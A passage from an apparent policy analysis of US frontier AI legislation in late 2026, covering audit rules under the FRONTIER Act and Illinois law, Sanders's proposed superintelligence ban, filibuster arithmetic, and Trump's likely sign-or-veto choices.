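Under the revision, Corvane would keep its audit and Bayline might have two. Bayline could probably hire one firm for both, because the independence rules are nearly identical. Illinois officials could also excuse Bayline from the state audit if they decided that the narrower federal audit was sufficient for the act's safe harbor.

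The Illinois audit would still apply to the two companies unless Anthropic's final wording covers audits. In that case, any outside check on them would come from an evaluator with no federal license.

### Sanders's ban and other proposals

Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence goes much further than any of these bills. He proposed it in response to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who feared the superintelligence that companies are racing to build. The ban addresses that fear by prohibiting them from building it, which safety frameworks and audits do not do.

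A ban would need a limit that companies can recognize before they exceed it. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but one at 10²⁶ operations would outlaw models that people already use, and a company with better methods could get around a higher one. A limit based on ability would match the danger better, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Lawmakers could combine the two, for example by requiring permission to train anything above a very high threshold, but that would be a licensing system rather than the ban Sanders proposed.

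The ban has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and Pritzker, who shares much of Sanders's alarm, declined to support the ban. The proposal may still help the FRONTIER Act, because federal audits look moderate next to a ban.

Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would help victims seek compensation, which the FRONTIER Act does not do because its fines go to the government.

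On 19 November, the day of Trahan's revision, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline is far from being a bill, but Maloy's involvement is evidence that some House Republicans want federal safety rules, even though the White House had opposed a frontier AI bill in her state earlier in the year.

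### The weeks before 3 January

The outgoing Republican Congress could still pass preemption before its term ends, but probably not through the FRONTIER Act. As of September, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, showed no action on the bill since 23 July, when the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. If the bill does not pass by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

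Adding a clause to a must-pass bill would be faster. House Republican leaders considered using the annual defense bill for this in 2025. But such a bill needs some Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to accept a federal cap on state AI rules in December when they can wait until January and write minimum standards that states may exceed. The industry seems to have reached the same conclusion. Broadband Breakfast described the industry's campaign for a single national standard as entering the next Congress "after a run of setbacks".

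### Democrats and the 60-vote rule

In the House, Democrats will have at least 259 seats, enough to pass an AI bill without Republican votes, but they have not settled on a bill. In June Axios expected that if Democrats won the House, they would use their own AI framework and not necessarily Trahan's bipartisan bill. Three House Democrats who lead the party's commission on AI had rejected her earlier draft. Her revision removes an important objection, but a chair could still choose to write a new bill.

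Hearings on AI fit easily into the House Democrats' 100-day agenda, but a bill to create a licensed profession and a new office in the Commerce Department would take months of committee work.

Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where a Senate version would probably begin. Her framework shows that catastrophic risk is one of her priorities. Her objections to the 2022 privacy bill suggest that she will insist on strong enforcement.

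With 56 Democrats in the Senate, supporters would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. In June, when Republicans controlled both chambers, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. His argument was sensible then, and the election has strengthened it. Democrats can now use either chamber to block a bill that would bar states from setting stricter rules, while Senate Republicans can filibuster a bill that would set federal minimum standards and let states go further.

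A simple majority of senators could end the 60-vote rule. That would help Democrats send bills to Trump but not override a veto, so it would gain them little on AI legislation before 2029.

### Sign, veto or do nothing

Szalinski writes that Democratic bills passed without Republican support will need Trump's signature. A bill also becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays. But if Congress adjourns before the ten days are up and cannot receive a veto, the unsigned bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto.

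Trump could find it convenient to let an AI safety bill become law without his signature. He calls the dangers a hoax, and this way he would not have to celebrate the law or explain a veto if an AI system later caused a disaster. It is still an unusual choice for him, because he enjoys signing ceremonies.

Past behavior makes a veto easier to predict. The administration has always objected to differences between the states' rules, and Jung recalls that Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". The July bill would have come close to setting one for frontier models, but the revised bill would add federal duties, which the White House has been reluctant to impose, and leave the state duties in place.

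If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. That would require every Democrat plus roughly 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Republican legislators in Illinois have supported frontier safety laws, but Republicans in Washington have rarely defied Trump in such numbers.

Pritzker hopes that Trump will instead "be willing to make a compromise". Trump set some precedent in 2025 by signing the Take It Down Act against AI-generated sexual images. But that law targeted a harm that almost nobody defends and cost the large AI developers very little.

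A compromise on frontier models would have to give Trump part of the single standard he wants. Congress could, for example, let companies file one incident report and one safety framework with the federal government and require every state to accept them, while states kept the power to order audits and to sue. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork. Read strictly, Pritzker's condition rules out such an arrangement, because it would override part of the Illinois act. But the act he signed already allows a version of it, since its safe harbor lets developers follow a federal standard that Illinois considers equivalent.

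Duckworth's plan to dare Trump to veto bills depends on her prediction that he would be too afraid to reject many of them. The dare is weaker for AI bills than for health insurance bills, because safety audits prevent disasters, and nobody can point to a prevented disaster in a campaign. That would change quickly if there were another incident like the one at Hugging Face and people were hurt this time.

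Democrats could also make AI rules harder for Trump to veto by putting them into a bill he needs. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Most Republicans had already voted for that bill, but a defense bill that imposed new AI duties and protected the Illinois act would give Republican senators a reason to block it before it reached him.
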